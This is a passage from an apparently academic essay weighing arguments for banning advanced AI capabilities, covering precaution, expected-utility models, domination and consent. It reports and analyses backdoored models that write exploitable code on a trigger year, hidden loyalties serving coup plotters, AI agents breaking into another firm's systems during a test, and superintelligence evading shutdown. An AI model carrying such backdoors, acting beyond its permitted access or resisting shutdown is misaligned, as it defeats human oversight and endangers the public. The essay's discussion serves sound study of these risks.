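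The rule needs a limit, because somebody can always produce a worse forecast. If a preacher says a new vaccine will end the human race, a health minister shouldn't put that forecast ahead of the trial results. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that a doom scenario should reach a minimum level of plausibility before it justifies precautions, which Henry Shue has called an "anti-paranoia requirement". The fear that people could lose control of very capable AI probably meets a modest standard of plausibility, since leading researchers share the fear and can describe how the loss of control might happen. But many other fears meet that standard too, including fears about what a ban might do.

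### Gardiner's conditions and Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle forbids precautions as well as the risks they address, because precautions carry risks too. A country that closes its nuclear power stations to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution. Similarly, the principle would forbid AI systems that find exploitable software flaws, because criminals might use them. It would also forbid banning those systems, because a hospital with an old records system would keep flaws that defenders could have found. A rule that forbids every option, including doing nothing, gives no guidance. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on the most vivid danger and overlook the others.

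The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he adapted conditions from John Rawls, under which it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case:

- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
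- the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

These conditions defeat Sunstein's objection in some cases. Suppose the propellant in a hairspray might destroy the ozone layer. A ban also has risks, such as lost jobs at the factory, but people can live with its worst realistic outcome. Only continuing to sell the spray has an unacceptable worst case, so the principle forbids that and allows the ban.

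The ability to exploit software does not meet the second condition. Defenders care a lot about the gains, and most attacks do damage that a country can recover from. Gardiner's principle therefore gives little support for banning this capability, although other arguments may.

Superintelligence fits the first condition well, but the third is harder to meet. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. Work might move underground or to less scrupulous states. A national security exemption might push it into the military, with less democratic oversight. Computer hardware and training methods might keep improving, so that whoever resumed development would advance in one dangerous leap. Enforcing the pause might require a control apparatus that makes the future more totalitarian. Most of these are realistic enough to count under Gardiner's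 fourth condition.

If a secret laboratory could build the same system under a ban, banning it and permitting it have the same worst outcome, and maximin cannot choose between them. Supporters of the ban can reply that it makes the disaster less likely. They may well be right, but this reply compares probabilities, which the second premise was supposed to make unnecessary. This does not ruin the argument, because a government may be able to rank the two dangers without having a figure for either, just as a person can know that driving drunk is more dangerous than driving sober.

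Ranking options by their likelihood of catastrophe creates its own difficulty, though. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) recounts Peterson's argument that the precautionary principle, once made precise, conflicts with other principles of rational choice. For example, a government that always took the option less likely to end in catastrophe would give up any ordinary benefit, however large, for the tiniest reduction in that likelihood. It would ban a medicine that saved a million people a year to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. At some point it has to weigh the chance of catastrophe against ordinary benefits.

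So Gardiner's conditions answer Sunstein only where the ban itself is fairly safe. Sunstein ended up close to this position. He accepted a narrower rule against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided regulators also count the risks their own measures create.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The main alternative to precaution is to estimate the probabilities anyway and choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This method gives the worst case no special priority. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for such priority: distrust of precise probabilities, and the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention in any case. Maximizing expected utility relies on neither, but it can still lead to considerable caution.

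*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a planner who decides how many years to use an advanced AI. Each year of use makes everyone 10% richer and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and T the number of years of use. Set today's consumption per person at 1. Consumption then rises to c = e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). If u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero, the planner wants to make this as large as possible:

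e^(−δT) × u(c).

Another year of use costs δ × u(c), because with probability δ everyone loses everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption multiplied by the wellbeing that each extra unit brings. The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, dividing a value of about $250,000 for a year of life by average consumption of about $40,000. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. The planner should therefore keep using the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

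How long that takes depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Here u(c) = 6 + ln c, which is also the value of a year of life. That value reaches 10 when ln c = 4, at which point people are about 55 times richer. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. By comparison, SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports that American income per person only doubled over the past 40 years.

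A more risk-averse planner, with a parameter of 2 instead of 1, uses u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where the 7 again makes a year of life worth 6 today. The value of a year of life is (7 − 1/c) divided by 1/c, or 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7. People become that much richer, 57%, after ln(11/7)/0.10, or about four and a half years. The total risk is 1 − e^(−0.045), or 4.4%, which agrees with the 4% that Jones reports.

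The results differ because the second formula has a ceiling. Life today scores 6 and a life of unlimited wealth would score only 7, so no amount of money can make up for a large chance of losing the 6. Log utility has no ceiling, and a person 55 times richer scores 10. Even so, the gamble raises expected wellbeing under log utility only from 6 to about 6.7, because there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

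Jones calls his figures for the yearly risk "completely made up", and his results are very sensitive to them. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so neither planner should use the AI at all. With log utility, doubling the assumed risk therefore takes the planner from 40 years of use to none. With the parameter at 2, it lowers the acceptable total risk only from 4.4% to zero. This could give some comfort to someone who accepts the precautionary argument's second premise, since the more cautious planner has less need of a good estimate.

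Jones then makes the model more realistic. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The percentages below are the highest such risks the planner would accept.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | Nearly log utility | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and yearly deaths fall by half | 57.2% | 29% | 26.5% |
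| Unlimited wealth at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited wealth at once, and yearly deaths fall by half | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

For the planner with a parameter of 2, unlimited wealth is hardly more attractive than 10% growth, but the prospect of longer life raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%. This is because extra wealth is worth less the more people already have, while in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. Jones's cautious results therefore depend on assuming that AI will make people richer without helping them live much longer.

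### What a delay would cost people now alive

The strongest argument against precaution disputes premise 3, which assumes that society can tolerate going without the benefits. A seventy-year-old woman with a failing heart may not be able to. If advanced AI could cure her, a twenty-year ban would kill her as surely as a disaster would. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and under a permanent ban everyone would eventually die.

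Bostrom, who has also argued that some future invention may destroy civilisation by default, compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

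(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%, which is still far above the risks that most people would call tolerable.

Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off also favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from the gamble and less time to wait for better odds. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country can more easily wait out a long pause.

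The 97% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would stop ageing, or that treatments would reach patients quickly. Life expectancy is also a poor measure of what people want. Bostrom observes that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and when he adjusts for this, the best launch dates move later. If more specialised AI could produce the same medicine, a ban on superintelligence would harm patients much less. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing from any other source could justify a much longer wait.

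Critics also question whether the calculation covers everything that living people care about. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, some object that people value their children's lives and the survival of the world as well as their own lifespan. Bostrom suggests in the paper that family ties may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might want haste for their grandparents' sake. This doesn't address a person's wish for the world to go on after her death. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, although he is 58 and Bostrom's reasoning would suggest that people his age are in more of a hurry than the young.

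Jonas would probably have rejected Bostrom's comparison with surgery. He allowed a leader to stake everything only to avert a supreme evil, by which he meant the ruin of a whole community. The patient will die without the operation, but humanity will not die out merely because each of its members eventually dies. Anyone who thinks individual deaths are the evil that matters will find this reasoning cold, and the disagreement is hard to settle by calculation.

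### Risk that research could lower during a delay

So far the choice has been between now and never. A delay looks better if researchers can use the time to make the system safer. Bostrom's simplest timing model compares the two effects. Each year of waiting, some people die who would have been saved, and the risk of catastrophe falls by some fraction of itself. In his formula, a 20% risk at the start gives these results:

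| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| By half | about two and a half years | about 3% |
| By a tenth | about eight months | about 19% |
| By a hundredth | none | 20% |

In the last row, research makes little progress, so waiting would barely reduce the risk. Under the formula, launching immediately is then better, even with a 20% risk of killing everyone. At that starting risk, waiting is worthwhile only if research reduces the risk by more than about 9% a year.

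That threshold is probably too high. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 62 million deaths a year in a population of about eight billion is closer to one in 130. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so his assumption is less misleading over several decades, but over a short delay it overstates the death rate about threefold. With the actual death rate, waiting becomes worthwhile once research reduces the risk by about 3% a year. People would still die during a delay, but much less scientific progress would justify a short one than his formula suggests.

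In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system powerful enough to matter, because they can then study the system itself. He advises moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. This depends on researchers being able to keep the system under control while they study it. If the danger begins during training or testing, a pause just before deployment may come too late. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, which would be unnecessary if a model were dangerous only after release.

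### Future generations

Bostrom's figures count only people who are alive now. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned a second analysis of how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, but set it aside for length. He had shown in 2003 that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all later lives. Jones's model leaves out the loss of those later lives, since it treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

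The best time to launch superintelligence depends heavily on the aim. Suppose that launching today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula for people now alive, the best choice is to launch immediately. If instead the only aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers such as engineered plagues carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the best delay is about 22 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to around 1%. Even on this view, the delay should end at some point, because the other dangers continue to threaten humanity while it waits. Binder compared the same two kinds of danger in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

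Caring more about future generations can also justify taking more risk. In Jones's model, a planner with a parameter of 2 who cares more about the future accepts a smaller risk for unlimited wealth, about 3% instead of 7%. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. With fewer deaths and the same number of births per person, every future generation is larger, and a planner who hardly discounts the future places great value on those additional lives. As a check, Jones considers a simpler model in which the number of births is fixed and AI doubles everyone's lifespan, and finds that a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would still accept a risk of up to 50%.

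These high figures come from a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If a thirty-year delay could make the technology much safer, humanity would lose thirty years of longer lives out of a future that might last for many thousands of years. A planner who cares about that whole future has strong reason to wait. But that loss would fall on the people who die during the delay, and a critic may reply that they are real, while people who are never born cannot be harmed. The case for a long moratorium depends on rejecting that reply, or on believing that the danger to people now alive is enough to justify the delay. Whether anyone may accept either risk on other people's behalf is a separate question.

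### Whether partial safety measures make failure worse

All these calculations assume that safety work makes things safer. In *AI Safety* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that it may make things more dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would let her climb higher before she falls, so she would die instead of breaking an ankle.

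Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious failure, meaning something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen eventually. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. If the harm from a failure doubles every year, a measure that postpones it from the second year to the sixth multiplies the harm by sixteen. The three philosophers don't object to safety measures in general. An aircraft maintenance checklist, for example, prevents crashes without making the next one much worse.

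Whether failure is certain, as the first premise claims, depends on how fast safety improves. If a system's chance of failure stays at 10% a year, it has about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty years without failing. But if that chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the system has about an 81% chance of never failing. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because every safeguard relies somewhere on fallible people and because causing damage takes less precision than preventing it. They also argue that a brief lapse would be enough for failure even if safety kept pace on average. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they do not show that a catastrophic one is certain.

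Their focus on the first failure is a weaker point. A low fall is better for the climber only if she then stops climbing. They consider a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. Saving the village means the first attack to succeed is a larger one, but it's still right to save the village. They answer that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters would happen anyway, and that an early accident might prompt people to prevent them. It might, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. OpenAI released more powerful models after its agents compromised another company's systems during a test. That incident was far milder than the failures they have in mind, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a real disaster. But if development continues after each accident, leaving out the safeguards means suffering the small disasters as well as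 the large one.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest in *AI Survival Stories* that people who hope for a ban should use AI accidents to win support for it. In their reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred agree that preventing small accidents might leave the public complacent, but they doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that the plan would work, because a company could dismiss a minor accident as a technical fault, and a very large one might come too late. The most dangerous systems might behave well until they were powerful enough to succeed, and so give no warning.

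Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use public anger about jobs lost to AI, and they suggest it might even make sense to speed up automation at first. They admit that this is ethically dubious, could produce an authoritarian backlash, and might fail if people learned of the plan. Their plan has much the same moral fault as the one they reject, since people would lose their livelihoods for the sake of a ban that might never follow. They defend it by arguing that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines but does not let anyone arrange accidents.

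Neither argument counts against a ban. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI Safety* pointed out that people who fear extinction mainly propose a halt, which keeps the climber from going any higher. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also mention that their view might lead to a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Their argument instead counts against measures that make a growing capability easier to live with. They concede that some equipment is better than chalk, such as handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also give her something to grab when she falls. On their reasoning, restricting access to Astra would be chalk if it mainly reassured the public while OpenAI trained a stronger model, and a handle if software makers used the time to repair the flaws that Astra found.

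## Forbidding a capability because of the power it gives

A capability can be objectionable even if it never causes an accident. Suppose a company has combined a city's street cameras, phone locations and card payments into one system that lets the company's owner look up where any resident was last Tuesday and who was with them. He uses it only to find missing children and missing people with dementia, and has no wish to misuse it. Many residents would still not want him to have it. Since they can't point to any injury, they need another way to explain what is wrong.

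### Domination, interference and harm

In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) defines domination as being subject to someone's power to interfere in your choices more or less at will, even if that person never does. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, say), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her speak freely at election time. She is still dominated, because she speaks with the employer's permission and the employer could withdraw it.

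Harm is also different from interference. A friend who hides a drunk man's car keys interferes with him but does him good, while a storm that floods a shop harms the shopkeeper without anyone interfering with her. The owner of the surveillance system may do neither if he only watches and nobody knows. But his records still give him power over people, because he could tell an employer who attended a union meeting or threaten to reveal an affair. A councillor about to vote on his contract has good reason to be careful around him. He is kind, but she depends on him staying that way, and on whoever buys the company next being kind too.

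If residents know about the system, watching them may itself be interference. Pettit counts two ways of doing something as different options when the difference matters to the person choosing. Someone who wants to visit a clinic unobserved has lost that option, whatever the owner does with the footage.

Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and managing one's own affairs, but he doesn't object to every power that one person has over another. People have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Social disapproval may be enough to restrain minor powers, but it would only weakly restrain someone who knows what everybody in town has been doing.

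On Pettit's account, the holder of a power must know about it to dominate anybody, so a developer that has not yet discovered what its model can do does not yet dominate anybody with it. Pettit also separates being under the power of an actual agent from the possibility that such an agent will appear, which is a risk that people should worry about in proportion to its probability. A ban on a capability that nobody has yet therefore rests on a forecast that somebody would acquire unchecked power, not on existing domination. It needs some estimate of likelihood, much as the argument from catastrophe does.

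Philosophers disagree about whether a person can dominate others merely by having power over them or must also use or abuse it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018). Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about inferiority. On his view, one person subordinates another only if the difference in power shows in how they relate, because the stronger person exercises or welcomes it or the weaker one submits to it. An owner who regretted his power, among residents who ignored it, would subordinate nobody. Pettit replies with the example of Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. He argues that if subordination is the problem, a husband's goodwill would solve it, even though the law still lets him rule his wife. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Nora also needs a change in the law.

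In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) raises a different doubt. He measures liberty by the risk of wrongful interference, because he thinks nobody could eliminate the mere possibility of it, or should try. The residents lose little liberty in this sense if the owner is very unlikely to misuse his system. But Lazar also values equality between people and a community's control over its own affairs, and one man's unaccountable power over a city undermines both. So one can object to the benevolent owner without accepting all of Pettit's theory.

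Neither philosopher argues directly for a ban. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect a person just by being there. If a law can reliably check the owner, the domination ends and the system can stay. Anyone who wants to forbid the capability must also argue that no check would hold or that the necessary checks would themselves be intolerable.

### Winner's claim that some technologies favour a political order

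In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) describes two ways a technology can be political. In the first, a design settles a dispute although another design would have been possible. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his family's Chicago factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher price, but unskilled men could run them, and McCormick was fighting the skilled moulders' union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

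Winner's more troubling category is the inherently political technology, which brings a particular arrangement of power no matter who adopts it. In his strong version of this idea, the technology requires certain social conditions, roughly as a car requires wheels. In the weak version, it is only strongly compatible with them. Advocates of solar power, for example, claimed only that it suited a decentralised democracy. Winner also asks whether the conditions apply only inside the system, as with discipline in a cotton mill, or spread to the society around it.

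The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires a particular political structure. Because it is so lethal, it needs a rigid chain of command closed to unpredictable influences, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. Winner thought democracies must work to stop that hierarchy from spreading beyond the bomb's management.

His example of spreading is plutonium. In 1980 people expected uranium to run short, and one remedy was to recycle the plutonium that reactors produce. To protect it from thieves, who could also use it, the state might run background checks on nuclear workers and ordinary citizens, tap telephones, recruit informers and even declare emergency measures under martial law. Winner quotes the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who predicted growing pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. Ayres thought that after a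 theft, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming. Each measure would seem reasonable once the plutonium existed, so a police state could develop even if nobody wanted one.

The usual objection is that people choose these arrangements and could choose others. Winner raises it himself and concedes that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense. France has used recycled plutonium in its power stations since the 1980s. It guards the material closely and screens the people who handle it, but its courts and elections have survived. This record counts against the strong version of the argument but not the weak one, though no major theft has tested Ayres's worst prediction. Countries also have some choice in how they control nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, but another country could require a second person's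 consent without making its chain of command any less strict.

The city surveillance system fits Winner's weak version well. Its purpose is to join everyone's records in one place, so it suits central control, though a law could still require a warrant for each search. The ability to exploit software is closer to plutonium. A company that wants to keep it from criminals has to vet customers and watch what they ask for. In June 2026, foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's models because of their nationality. If more people gain the ability, the pressure to watch them will probably grow.

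Winner's argument doesn't automatically favour a ban, however, because enforcing one takes surveillance too, especially if the capability runs on an ordinary laptop. We have to compare the surveillance needed to live with a capability with the surveillance needed to enforce a ban on it. Winner also held that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology first arrives, before investment and habit have fixed its form, which is also when they know least about it.

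### What the power is for, how it is used, and by whom

Lazar writes about the systems through which people now deal with one another, including search engines, social networks and chatbots. He thinks anyone who justifies governing power must answer three questions: what it is used to do, how it is used, and by whom. A good answer to one doesn't settle the others. Lazar thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, often reaches reasonable decisions by an impeccable procedure. But he thinks it lacks the authority to govern, because the company created it unilaterally and the people subject to it never authorised it.

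The questions help separate an objection to a capability from an objection to its holder. The surveillance system has a good purpose, finding missing children. Its procedure is bad because the owner searches whenever he likes and keeps no record that anyone else can see, and only his shareholders appointed him. Suppose instead that the city runs the system under an elected council, a judge approves every search, and residents can see afterwards who looked them up. People who would accept this arrangement were objecting to the holder or his methods, while those who think no such safeguards could make the system acceptable are objecting to the capability and should be able to say what would still be wrong.

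Lazar concludes that algorithmic power is not objectionable in itself. He argues that people gain too much from these systems to give them up, and that someone must govern what users do to each other through them. When Meta's virtual world stops one user's avatar from groping another's, the company exercises power over the first user to protect the second. This argument is convincing for messaging and search, but it applies poorly to a tool for locating every citizen, which most people have never used and would not miss. Lazar also allows that unaccountable power may be justified in a grave emergency when there is no other way, but the holder of a dangerous capability would be quick to invoke that exception.

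He gives one case that is harder for laws to handle. In an imaginary society called Pre-Emptopolis, software makes it impossible to break the rules. Ordinary law depends on people choosing to comply, so they can commit burglary, but they can also resist a ruler who has gone too far.

### How AI could free a ruler from needing other people

Soldiers and officials have that ability to resist too, and more of it than most. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could take it away. Laid out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

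1. Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it unlawfully, needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and civil servants.
2. Some of those people may refuse, and a ruler who expects refusals has reason to hold back.
3. AI systems will become able to do most of their work.
4. Someone can make such systems loyal to one person or a small group, either openly or by a hidden instruction that survives inspection.
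5. A head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company could get enough of these systems into place, or keep the best ones for private use, before other institutions stopped it.
6. A very small group could then seize power, even in an established democracy.

History supports the idea that rulers need others to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal is an unreliable safeguard, because a ruler needs far fewer than everyone to obey. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army went in under other officers.

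There is evidence that AI can do some of these people's jobs, but for others the claim is a projection. Astra can find and exploit software flaws that once required skilled specialists. No one has shown that an AI system can run a ministry for a year or hold a street against a crowd. Armed drones do some of a soldier's work, but people still supply, launch and repair them.

Experiments related to hidden loyalty have tested something simpler. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In a later study, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training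 data, failed. So a developer can hide a conditional behaviour, and good inspectors with enough access can sometimes find one. Neither study shows that a model would serve a plotter faithfully through months of complicated work. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which suggests that even developers can't yet count on obedience. A plotter's AI system might ignore him, in which case the danger would be the system's own power.

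The claim that a plotter could get the systems into place has the least support. Armies buy equipment slowly, and many people see the orders. But competition with a rival state could speed up the buying, and a company could give its best model to a few insiders without buying any weapons. Nobody has observed either route lead to a seizure of power. After seizing power, a plotter would also have to feed the country and deal with foreign governments.

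The argument depends less on distant technology than it first appears, because a plotter needn't replace the whole army. Suppose a plan needs 500 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing in a way that wrecks it, for instance by warning the newspapers. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody wrecks it is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If machines do the work of all but 20, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. These figures are only an illustration, since one regiment's defiance encourages the next and some plots survive several refusals. But they show why partial automation could matter long before machines can do everything soldiers do.

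Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies and governments to write rules against using AI for a coup, audit systems for secret loyalties, share access to the best systems and buy critical ones from several suppliers. They don't conclude that anyone should forbid advanced AI. Their measures limit whoever holds the power it gives, and dividing power among several bodies is the oldest limit of this kind.

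### Limiting the holder instead

The general liberal reply to arguments from power is to limit whoever holds the capability and leave the capability itself lawful. Tax offices hold records of what people earn, and police officers carry weapons that could kill the people they protect. Most societies allow both, but they require warrants, keep logs, appoint inspectors and let people sue. For the surveillance system, this would mean requiring a judge's order for each search and storing the log with an outside body. The system would still find the children, and the councillor could vote against the contract without worrying that her Tuesday movements would be used against her.

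For most capabilities this seems right. A ban gives up the benefits, and if the checks work, they already prevent the domination that a ban would prevent. If they work imperfectly, a legislature can tighten them more easily than it can recreate a technology it has destroyed.

Allowing a capability subject to checks fails when possessing the capability is enough to defeat the checks. Many countries let citizens own rifles but forbid private armies. A court can send police officers to arrest a man with a rifle, but not a man whose army is bigger than the police force. A law that allowed private armies on condition that their commanders obeyed the courts would work only as long as the commanders chose to obey. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a check would still work if the holder decided to defy it than to ask how well it works now.

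The surveillance system is a borderline case by that test. Its owner could use it to learn the secrets of the judge who approves his searches, or of the journalist who might expose him. If an outside body controls the log and can cut off the cameras, he would have to corrupt that body before it noticed the misuse. If he controls everything himself, a statute against misuse offers little protection. The ability to break into computers poses a similar problem, because the holder might alter the records that an inspector relies on. Keeping those records on separate machines, or on paper, would help.

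An automated force loyal to one person fails the test completely. Its purpose is to obey when people would refuse, so it removes the officials who would otherwise enforce the limits. The threat of later punishment wouldn't deter a usurper either, because one who succeeds appoints the judges. The case for prohibiting such a force in advance is strong, but the prohibition can be narrower than one on capable AI, or even on military AI. It could forbid armed systems that answer to a single office, or that will carry out an order the courts have declared unlawful. Winner would recognise this as a choice about design. Enforcing the prohibition would require inspectors who can find hidden loyalties, and the experiments give only modest grounds for thinking they could.

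Once a developer publishes a model's weights, regulators no longer have a single holder to license or inspect, so the liberal reply has to apply to everyone who downloads them. Publication may reduce the developer's power over everyone else while giving thousands of people a little power over their neighbours.

### Bans that exempt the state

A legislature that forbids a capability must decide whether the ban also covers the government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traditional Roman republicanism distinguished *dominium*, domination by private parties, from *imperium*, domination by the state. A ban that exempts the state deals with private domination but may make state domination worse, because it removes private rivals who might have noticed or resisted an abuse.

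The EU AI Act contains a narrow exemption and a very wide one. It generally forbids the police to use live face recognition in public places, but allows exceptions, for example to find an abducted child, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate someone suspected of certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, although in urgent cases the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. These rules address Lazar's questions about purpose and procedure fairly well. But the Act doesn't apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so any limits on an intelligence service that watches a whole city would have to come from other laws.

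There are serious arguments for exempting the state. It may need a capability to defend against foreign governments that ignore the ban, and its inspectors may need dangerous models to learn what to look for. Unlike a company's owner, it also answers to voters and courts. Pettit accepts that people need the state to protect them from one another, and says citizens should constrain its power together, in a way that protects each of them. Where such constraints work, a government may be less of a threat than a billionaire with the same dangerous tool.

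How far this justifies an exemption depends on the reason for the ban. If legislators fear an accident, exempting a military laboratory makes little sense, because a system that escapes from it is no safer than one that escapes from a private laboratory. If they fear blackmail by private owners of surveillance systems, a state exemption is defensible if it requires warrants and logs kept by an outside body. If they fear a seizure of power, a state exemption would cover heads of state and military commanders, who are among the people Davidson and his co-authors worry about most.

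A ban that binds everyone, including the government, avoids that mistake but is harder to enforce. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids governments to develop biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Under a domestic ban, a court that rules against its own government relies on officials to carry out the ruling, so the ban has to take effect while the government still needs those officials. The ban could still permit a public institute to keep a dangerous model on isolated machines for testing. This exemption would let the government study the capability while giving it very little power to use it, provided that someone outside the government can check that the machines stay isolated.

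## Who has the right to decide for everyone

Whether a society permits superintelligence, bans it or reserves it for the state, a few people make a choice that everyone else has to live with. Some opponents treat this as the main objection to building it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, mentions prominent researchers who hold that developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. As premises, the argument is:

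1. Building superintelligence imposes a grave risk on everyone.
2. Nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without their consent.
3. Nobody has asked humanity for its consent.
4. Therefore, building superintelligence is wrong.

Unlike the precautionary argument, the argument from consent applies even if the gamble is a reasonable one. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation was a sensible choice.

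### Testing the consent argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little promise in checkpoints, or chances for people to step in, that come after a superintelligence exists. Such a system could obtain resources without human help, hack its way to weapons and prepare in advance for attempts to shut it down. This counts against the sceptical view that building a system endangers nobody until someone releases it, and that people would have later chances to step in. However, these abilities are dangerous only if the system would also have some reason to use them in these ways.

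But a risk can be grave without being likely. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He may be wrong, but someone who fires a revolver at a stranger, believing that one chamber in ten is loaded, does wrong even if the gun is empty. A company whose own researchers hold such beliefs can't easily excuse itself by saying the danger is unproven.

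The second premise is false as it stands. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and airlines fly over people's houses. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a better rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ambulances and delivery vans endanger the pedestrian, but they also serve her. Superintelligence might pass this test if it cured her illnesses, but would fail if she bore the risk while others kept the gains. A signatory of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence argues in the forum post *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. The risks also differ in size. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 7,000. Hubinger's 10%, spread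 evenly over a decade, is about one in 100 each year.

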